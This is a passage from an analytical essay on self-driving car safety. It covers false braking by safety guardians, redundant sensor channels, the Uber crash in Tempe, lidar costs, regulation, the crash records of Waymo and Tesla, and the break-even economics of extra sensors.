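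Two channels can also do better if the rule changes with the conditions. The trade site Electronics360 describes systems whose designers decide in advance which sensors to trust in which conditions. Suppose 1 per cent of hazards occur in fog, the camera misses half of those and 1 in 1,000 of the rest, and the radar misses 1 in 100 everywhere. The camera alone misses about 6 hazards in 1,000, and the radar alone misses 10. A car that follows the camera in clear weather and the radar in fog misses about 1.1 in 1,000. This works only if the car can tell that it is in fog, and NHTSA is examining that ability in Tesla's cars.

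### Why most vetoes can be false

A car with one driving policy and one guardian brakes if either detects a hazard. The guardian can add braking but can't cancel the policy's. Once the policy rarely brakes for nothing, the car's unnecessary braking comes mostly from the guardian detecting hazards that aren't there.

Most of a guardian's vetoes can be false even if it is very accurate, because the policy seldom gives it anything to catch. The share of vetoes that are correct is

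F(1 − m) / (F(1 − m) + G)

where F is the number of dangerous plans the policy makes per hour, m is the share of those that the guardian misses, and G is the number of false vetoes per hour.

Suppose the guardian checks the plan ten times a second and raises a new false alarm in one check per million. At 36,000 checks an hour, that means a false veto about every 28 hours, or 360 in 10,000 hours. In those 10,000 hours, the policy from the earlier examples makes one dangerous plan, which the guardian almost certainly catches, so only about 1 veto in 360 is correct. The fleet that drives 100,000 hours a day would have ten dangerous plans and 3,600 false vetoes every day.

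If engineers make the policy ten times safer and leave the guardian alone, only 1 veto in 3,600 is correct, and the guardian can do more harm than good. Suppose 1 false veto in 1,000 causes a rear-end crash. For each crash it prevents, the guardian causes 0.36 crashes with the original policy and 3.6 with the safer one. Most of these would be less severe than driving into a truck at full speed, so counting crashes exaggerates the harm. But Törngren and colleagues warn that simply stopping can be very risky in places such as a tunnel or the left lane of a motorway.

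The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the fatal crash in Tempe. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking.

Regulators also test for ghosts. *Reducing Phantom Braking in ADAS with Thermal-Fused AI*, by the thermal camera maker FLIR, describes two such tests in FMVSS 127, the American standard for automatic emergency braking. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h towards a steel plate in its lane, and in the other it drives at the same speed between two vehicles standing in the lanes on either side. A system that passes both can handle two well-known causes of ghosts, but a few test runs are not enough to show whether it produces one ghost in 28 hours or one in 10,000.

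### How to reduce needless braking

One remedy is to wait until the hazard appears in several frames in a row. If a sensor produced false detections independently in 1 frame in 1,000, the chance of one in each of three given frames would be one in a billion. But a metal plate can return the same misleading echo in every frame, so waiting removes only false detections that don't persist. Waiting also makes faint objects harder to detect. A sensor that detects a tyre in 90 per cent of frames, independently each time, detects it in three given frames in a row only 73 per cent of the time.

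Waiting also uses up distance. At ten frames a second, waiting for two extra frames takes 0.2 seconds, and a car at 30 metres per second travels 6 metres in that time. If the car in the truck example could only just have stopped in time without the wait, it would hit the truck at about 9 metres per second.

Checking only the planned path, as the Munich guardian does, removes ghost detections at the side of the road. It doesn't help with road plates and overhead signs, which lie in or above the path. The guardian also reacts later to a person walking towards the path, unless it predicts where they are going.

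If the guardian detects a possible hazard early enough, the car can slow gently while the sensors collect more evidence. Suppose the guardian detects something 150 metres ahead and the car brakes at 3 metres per second squared for one second. Its speed drops from 30 to 27 metres per second, and it travels 28.5 metres. If the detection was a ghost and disappears, the passengers will hardly have noticed the braking. If it is the overturned truck, 121 metres remain, and the car needs only about 66 to stop, even with the half-second delay. A lidar that first detects the truck at 80 metres leaves no time for this, so longer range can reduce needless braking as well as misses.

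Designers can also let each sensor veto only what it measures well. The camera might veto a plan to run a red light, the lidar a path through a solid object in clear air, and the radar a plan that closes too fast on a moving vehicle. Suppose an older radar produces a ghost every 10 hours, and 95 per cent of its ghosts come from stationary metal. If it can veto only for moving objects, a ghost causes a veto once every 200 hours. But the radar would then give no protection against an overturned truck in fog, which the camera and lidar may miss.

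### The Safety Shell simulations

A car doesn't have to respond to a disagreement by braking. It can also look for a path that every channel accepts. Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023), in *The Safety Shell*, tested this idea by simulating six designs:

- **Single channel:** one driving system with no check.
- **Simple checker:** a driving system and a safety channel with its own picture of the road, which triggers emergency braking if the planned path is unsafe.
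- **Shared free space:** the same two channels, but the planner may use only the space that both consider empty.
- **Two checkers:** one planner and two safety channels, with a fixed response such as hard braking if any channel's picture shows that the car is breaking a safety limit.
- **Safety Shell, two channels:** two complete driving systems and software that chooses between their paths.
- **Safety Shell, three channels:** the same with a third driving system, limited to 50 km/h.

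Every tenth of a second, the Shell tests each system's path against every system's picture of the road. If the current path leads to a collision in any picture, it calculates how long the car can continue before emergency braking would come too late. It then considers switching to another system's safe path and uses emergency braking only as a last resort.

The Shell doesn't switch paths immediately, because a false alarm may clear. In one run, the main system placed a pedestrian well away from the road, while the other system correctly predicted that the pedestrian would step into the car's path. When the car had 1.6 seconds left before it would need emergency braking, the Shell kept to the main system's path. When 1.5 seconds were left, which was the limit set for the other system, the Shell switched to that system's path.

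Hanselaar and colleagues suggest estimating such limits from the difference between two braking distances:

waiting limit = (v²/2a − v²/2b) / v

Here a is the deceleration that passengers can accept and b is the deceleration in emergency braking. At 20 metres per second, with a = 3.5 and b = 8 metres per second squared, the limit is 1.6 seconds, which leaves the system that takes over enough distance to stop without braking harder than a.

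The researchers ran the designs at speeds from 8 to 25 metres per second and deliberately introduced faults. Some faults made a channel miss an object, and others made the second channel report a pedestrian who was not there. A trip counted as completed if the car reached its goal within a reasonable time.

| Design | Collisions, main channel misses an object | Trips completed, same fault | Collisions, main and second channels both miss it | Trips completed, ghost pedestrian in lane | Average peak braking for the ghost (m/s²) |
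|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 100% | 0% | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Simple checker | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 8 |
| Shared free space | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.6 |
| Two checkers | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 8 |
| Safety Shell, two channels | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.2 |
| Safety Shell, three channels | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.2 |

A third channel prevented every collision when the first two missed the same object. When the first two both wrongly predicted that a merging vehicle would stop, designs with two channels crashed in 72 per cent of runs, and those with three never crashed. When the first two channels detected the danger but planned badly, even the simple checker avoided every collision, because its emergency braking still worked.

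The third channel did not solve the problem of ghosts by itself. The design with two checkers brakes if any picture shows a violation, so it braked at full force for a pedestrian who did not exist. The Shell also responds to a hazard that appears in only one picture, but it steers around the hazard. This makes ghosts less disruptive but no rarer, and it needs free space beside the car. Hanselaar and colleagues expect crowded streets to be harder, because each system may reject the others' paths, and in the worst case the car would not move at all.

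The researchers chose which channels would fail, and the third always worked. The 0 per cent in the table therefore measures what a working third channel can do, not how often it would work when the other two had failed. The researchers say there is no method for measuring how different two channels are. When they compared their design with others, they gave the other designs' safety channels the same quality of perception as the main channel, which probably made those designs look better than they would be in practice. They call it a fallacy to extend the results to all driving.

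### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 testing Uber's driving system in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car also had City Safety, Volvo's own emergency braking system, which uses radar and a camera to detect vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving.

The NTSB's report gives two reasons for this. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to choose between the systems if both sent it braking commands.

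Uber's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, and its lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car. It placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

The software then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had built in this delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. The delay applied when avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than a set limit. It gave the software time to confirm the hazard and the operator time to take over. But the car did not alert the operator when the delay began, and she was looking down towards her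 phone, which was streaming a television show. When the delay ended, the system could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, so by design it sounded an alert and planned only to slow gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Removing the delay alone would not have prevented the crash. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to brake fully. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph if it had braked under this limit from the moment the software recognised the emergency. With the limit Uber adopted after the crash, which is four times higher, it would have hit her at about 23 mph.

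Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done, with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. Even if the driver did not react, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to get out of the way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

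The simulation assumed ideal sensors. The real car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which City Safety could respond to pedestrians. But when Thatcham Research in Britain repeated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of safety by switching off Volvo's system without replacing everything it could do. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

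The crash is only weak evidence that a guardian needs its own sensors, because Uber's radar and lidar had detected the woman in time. A separate program using the same data might have stopped the car if it had predicted where she was going. A guardian that checked only the planned path would have reacted about 1.5 seconds before impact, when the lidar first placed her partly in the car's lane. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car would still have been travelling at about 25 mph when it reached her position.

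Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with Volvo's system switched on. It had moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command has priority in which circumstances. It had also removed the one-second delay, and it reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms. But the cars now drove at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this is little evidence of how often they would have braked for false alarms at 45 mph.

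## What extra sensors cost and what the driving record shows

### What a lidar costs

The spinning roof lidars on early self-driving cars cost about $75,000 each, too much for ordinary cars. Prices have since fallen to a few hundred dollars. The best public evidence is in the accounts of Hesai, a Chinese company that sells more car lidars than most of its rivals. Hesai (2025) reported revenue of $111.7 million on 441,398 lidars for the third quarter of 2025, or about $253 each. Hesai (2026) reported $126.9 million on 628,275 lidars for the second quarter of 2026, or about $202 each.

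These are averages over everything Hesai sells, from cheap units for small robots to long-range units for cars, so a long-range car lidar may cost more. The 2026 revenue also includes the first sales of motorised joints for robots, so lidars brought in slightly less than $202 each. According to IT之家's *禾赛科技 2026 财年第三季度归母净利润 8079 万元，同比增长 13.7%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's results, revenue in the third quarter of 2026 rose 34 per cent on the year before while lidar shipments rose 65 per cent. Revenue per lidar therefore kept falling, by about 19 per cent in a year, even with the robot joints included.

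Hesai expects a Level 3 car to carry three to six lidars worth about $500 to $1,000 in total, or roughly $170 each. Hesai wants carmakers to fit more lidars, but its forecast agrees with the averages in its accounts. Templeton estimates that a part adds two to five times its own cost to a car's list price, so a $200 lidar would add $400 to $1,000.

Imaging radar is harder to price, because the large suppliers sell it alongside many other parts and do not report its revenue separately.

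Waymo does not publish what its sensors cost, but it has reduced the number per car. The fifth-generation car has 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars. When Waymo presented the sixth generation in August 2024, it listed 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. Waymo says the new 17-megapixel cameras cost no more than traditional automotive cameras and that each covers more of the scene, so the car needs fewer of them. It attributes part of the savings on lidar and radar to their spread in consumer cars.

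### The less visible costs

Besides buying the sensors, a robotaxi company pays for the electricity they use. Suppose lidar and radar, with the extra computing they need, draw 100 watts. A robotaxi that covers 300,000 miles at an average of 10 miles per hour runs for 30,000 hours, so the sensors use 3,000 kilowatt-hours, which costs $450 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is a small sum over a car's life, though the power draw also reduces an electric car's range.

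Sensors on the outside of a car also get dirty and broken. Waymo's sixth generation has cleaning systems to keep raindrops, grime and ice off the cameras. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, notes that a very minor impact can damage exposed sensors and leave the car unable to drive. It counts 372 incidents on public roads in which a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel hit or touched something, over about 50 million miles. At that rate, a robotaxi has about two such contacts in 300,000 miles. After each one, a technician may have to replace a sensor or check that it still lines up with the others.

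The largest hidden cost of a separate radar-lidar channel may be people, because the channel needs its own perception software, and so its own engineers, training data and tests. If that costs $100 million a year for five years, it comes to $50,000 per car for a company with 10,000 cars and $500 per car for a carmaker with a million. Validation adds to this, and Gottschalk and colleagues' estimates show that even a slight correlation between the channels' failures can multiply the cost of validation several hundred times.

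### Carmakers change their minds in both directions

Volvo said it dropped lidar from the EX90 to limit its supply-chain risk, and blamed the American lidar maker Luminar for failing to meet its contract. Luminar filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. Volvo's decision is therefore poor evidence that lidar adds little to safety. It does show that a carmaker that designs its safety case around an unusual part depends on the company that makes it, a risk not included in the part's price.

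In the same month, the American electric-car maker Rivian announced that its R2 model would get a lidar from late 2026, in addition to 11 cameras and five radars. Rivian said that lidar would supply detailed three-dimensional data and redundant sensing, and would help the car detect hazards in rare situations. Musk rejects these arguments, which Rivian made after the price of lidar had fallen.

Lidar is spreading fastest in China. Hesai said in November 2025 that its two largest driver-assistance customers had chosen its lidars for all their 2026 models, but XPeng left lidar off the P7+. These decisions reflect the costs and sales that companies expect. The companies made them before any had crash data comparing cars with and without lidar.

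### What regulators require

None of the main rules explicitly requires a second type of sensor. UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 driving on motorways, sets performance requirements for the sensing system instead. For cars that drive themselves at up to 60 km/h, the system must detect at least 46 metres ahead, across the car's own lane and the lanes on either side. At 60 km/h, the car in the truck example would stop in 28 metres, so the rule leaves room for gentler braking. The system must also detect when conditions such as fog reduce its range, and respond, for example by slowing down or handing over to the driver.

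One clause comes close to requiring redundancy. Under it, a single perception mistake made while all equipment is working should not lead to a hazardous event, and the maker has to explain to the approval body how its design prevents this. Separate camera, radar and lidar channels are an obvious way to comply, but a maker could try to comply by running two different methods on the same images. Approval would then depend on evidence that the two methods fail separately, which is hard to produce. Drafts of a broader UN regulation for driverless vehicles took a similar approach and would require makers to present a safety case for the whole system.

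The American emergency-braking standard, FMVSS 127, also leaves the choice of sensor to the maker. The version NHTSA issued in 2024 would require new cars and light trucks, by September 2029, to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and to brake for pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. The car must warn the driver if something blocks a sensor. A camera-only car can comply if it passes the tests. The tests do not include fog, where radar would help most. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's cameras in low visibility likewise concerns how well the system works, and no American rule would have required Tesla to keep its radar.

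China approves Level 3 cars model by model. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved the first two, a Changan for traffic jams at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and an Arcfox for speeds up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing. The pilot rules require makers to show how the car handles faults, the limits of its sensing and the handover to the driver, but they do not list required sensors. Hesai, which sells lidars, attributes the trend towards several lidars per Level 3 car to "safety redundancy and new regulations". It has a commercial interest in that explanation, which may describe how makers choose to satisfy the rules.

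### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. On its safety data page, Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
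| With a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row comes from only three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Allowing for chance in such a small count, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent. Waymo's staff published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, and other researchers can check the counts against the federal crash reports that Waymo lists.

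Human drivers do not report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the human rate for injury crashes would be 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's reduction would be 74 per cent. Waymo also weights the human rates towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous, but it lacks the data to do the same for time of day. The comparison covers surface streets but not freeways.

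In an independent check, Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars on public roads between July 2021 and December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 per cent. When they counted only those crashes, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

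The two analyses agree on the overall picture but differ on some cities. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Most of the gap probably comes from Waymo's two adjustments, since Teoh and colleagues used police reports from the whole urban area. Waymo calculates a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes there, and Teoh and colleagues calculate about 76 per cent. The choice of human benchmark can therefore affect the result as much as any equipment on the car.

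Injury figures also make driverless cars look safer than they are, because the cars are often empty. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes as reportable, and the car was empty in 31 of them. A possible injury occurred in 19 per cent of the crashes with an empty car, compared with 45 per cent when someone was on board.

The types of crash give some indication of what a guardian can add. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had 404. With pedestrians they had 7, compared with 93. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Among two-vehicle crashes in the IIHS sample, a Waymo car ran into the back of the other vehicle in two and was hit from behind in 13, and better sensors would do little to prevent those 13.

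Needless braking should make a car more likely to be hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that this happened to Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than to human drivers, though with so few crashes the true rate could be anywhere from 65 per cent lower to slightly higher. If Waymo's cars brake for obstacles that aren't there, they don't do it often enough to make this rate clearly worse than a human's.

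*Data* (2026), an Arizona newspaper article on Waymo's safety figures that covers the federal reports, describes one more death. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them.

Shashua's estimate that human drivers go 50,000 hours between injury accidents assumes about 6 million such accidents a year. According to Waymo's page, police recorded 5.93 million crashes in 2022, including those without injuries. He therefore seems to have used the wrong total, and human drivers go longer than 50,000 hours between injury accidents. His other figures, including the fleet table, scale with the 50,000-hour estimate.

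### Tesla's record

Tesla's driverless record is much shorter. Compton's *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (2026) reported the company's total in July. By October, Tesla claimed 3.11 million driverless miles since January without an injury, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), which its publisher says was drafted with AI. The October total excludes miles with a safety monitor in the car.

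Zero injuries in 3.11 million miles is good evidence that Tesla's cars are not very dangerous. If they had injury crashes at 1.42 per million miles, the rate Teoh and colleagues found for human drivers in Austin, they would be expected to have about 4.4 in that distance, and the chance of having none would be about 1 in 80. At Waymo's rate of 0.67, the chance of none would be about 1 in 8. The record is therefore consistent with Waymo's rate, but also with a rate of 0.96, which is over 40 per cent higher. It is almost no evidence about serious injuries, because human drivers would average fewer than one in that distance.

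The roads were also easy. NHTSA's file contains 43 reports of crashes involving Tesla's robotaxis, with a median speed before the crash of 1 mph. The highest was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026). In September 2026, the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, crashed four times with test drivers aboard, including once at 53 mph on a Philadelphia highway. Two of the crashes caused minor injuries. Tesla withheld the crash descriptions, so outsiders can't tell who was at fault.

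Earlier reports made Tesla look far worse. Jacobs (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, counted nine crashes in about 500,000 miles between July and November 2025. That is one per 55,000 miles, compared with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers. But the human figure counts crashes, while a company's own reports count its crashed vehicles. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so American drivers in 2022 had 1.9 recorded crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Many of the nine were also probably too minor for a person to report. If the IIHS share of 22 per cent applied, two would remain, or about four per million miles, which is close to the human rate of 4.06 in the IIHS study. However, all of those cars carried a safety monitor who could step in, so the software alone may have been worse.

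CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) counted 14 crashes by January, two of them with minor injuries. In at least two of the crashes, a remote operator was driving instead of the software, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In one of them, the operator drove up a kerb and into a metal fence.

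### Why the records cannot isolate the sensors

Waymo's cars have lidar and radar, and Tesla's don't, but the two services also differ in almost everything else:

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Miles without a driver | 271.3 million to June 2026 | 3.11 million, January to mid-October 2026 |
| Published mileage | by city, with crash lists | company totals |
| Roads | city streets, and freeways until a pause in May 2026 | mostly slow streets and car parks |
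| Maps | detailed maps as an input | navigation directions |
| Remote staff | advise the software | can also drive the car |
| Crash descriptions | used by outside researchers | many withheld as confidential |

Any one of these could account for a difference in crash rates. The reporting threshold also changed. Until June 2025, companies had to report any contact, however slight, but the threshold is now closer to the one for police reports, so Waymo's count before that date isn't comparable to Tesla's after it. Dividing Tesla's 43 reports by its 3.11 million miles doesn't give a valid crash rate either, because many of the crashes happened with a safety monitor aboard and the mileage excludes those trips.

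Sensors alone don't explain Waymo's record. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, also used cameras, lidar and radar, but it stopped driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* lists 50 reportable Cruise crashes between 2021 and 2024, compared with 89 for Waymo, but gives no crash rate for Cruise because only Waymo publishes its mileage.

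Even if two fleets differed only in their sensors, it would take a very long time to detect a small effect. If lidar and radar cut injury crashes by about a tenth, from 0.74 to 0.67 per million miles, each fleet would need to drive about 2.3 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Detecting a reduction by half, from 0.74 to 0.37, would take about 65 million miles per fleet, so a company that ran such a test could soon learn from road records whether the effect is large.

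### A break-even calculation

Extra sensors pay for themselves if the crashes they prevent cost more than the sensors do. With C for the extra cost per car, M for its lifetime miles and V for the cost of an average injury crash, the sensors have to prevent

C / (M × V)

injury crashes per mile. The values below are illustrative, and a reader who doubts one can replace it. V is $200,000, which includes an allowance for the rare crashes that kill someone, and the robotaxi drives 300,000 miles over about five and a half years.

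| Extra cost per robotaxi | Assumption | Lifetime cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four lidars and six radars | $300 each | $3,000 |
| Computing, mounts and wiring | | $2,500 |
| Electricity | 100 watts for 30,000 hours | $450 |
| Cleaning and calibration | half an hour a month at $50 an hour | $1,650 |
| Repairs after minor contacts | $1,000 for each of 2.2 contacts | $2,200 |

The total is $9,800. To justify that cost, the sensors have to prevent 0.17 injury crashes per million miles, or one for every 20 cars over their lifetimes. A single lidar that adds $1,000 to the price of a private car with a life of 150,000 miles has to prevent 0.03 per million miles, or one for every 200 cars. That is about 2 per cent of the human injury-crash rate in the IIHS study, so a lidar that made a driver's emergency braking even slightly better could justify its price.

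A separate perception team changes the result for a small fleet. At the $500 million assumed earlier for the team and its tests:

| Fleet | Total extra cost per car | Injury crashes to prevent, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $60,000 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | $15,000 | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 | $10,500 | 0.18 |

The first figure is higher than the total injury crash rate for Waymo's cars, which is 0.67 per million miles, and other drivers appear to cause most of those crashes.

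Whether a guardian with its own sensors can prevent that many depends on how good the driving policy is. In the earlier example with equal numbers of decision and sensing errors, a guardian with its own sensors left 30 fewer failures per million hours than one that shared the policy's cameras, or 3 fewer per million miles at 10 mph. If half of those failures would injure someone, the sensors prevent 1.5 injury crashes per million miles, enough to pay for themselves in all three fleets. If the channels share more failures, so that the guardian catches only 60 per cent of the sensing errors instead of 90, the figure drops to 0.75 and the smallest fleet no longer breaks even. If the policy fails a tenth as often, even a guardian that catches 90 per cent of the sensing errors prevents only 0.15, too few for any of the fleets to break even.

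False detections reduce the benefit further. The guardian that brakes for nothing once in 28 hours adds 3.6 crashes per million miles if one in 1,000 of those stops causes a rear-end crash. If one in ten of those crashes injures someone, that is 0.36 injury crashes per million miles, twice as many as the sensors need to prevent in the largest fleet.

The calculation values every injury crash at $200,000, but a single crash can cost a robotaxi company far more. Teoh and colleagues point out that Uber and Cruise each lost their programme because of one crash. Extra sensors for a fleet of 10,000 cars would cost $600 million, including the cost of the team. A company that valued its programme at $5 billion would recover that sum if the sensors lowered the chance of a programme-ending crash by 12 percentage points over the life of the fleet.
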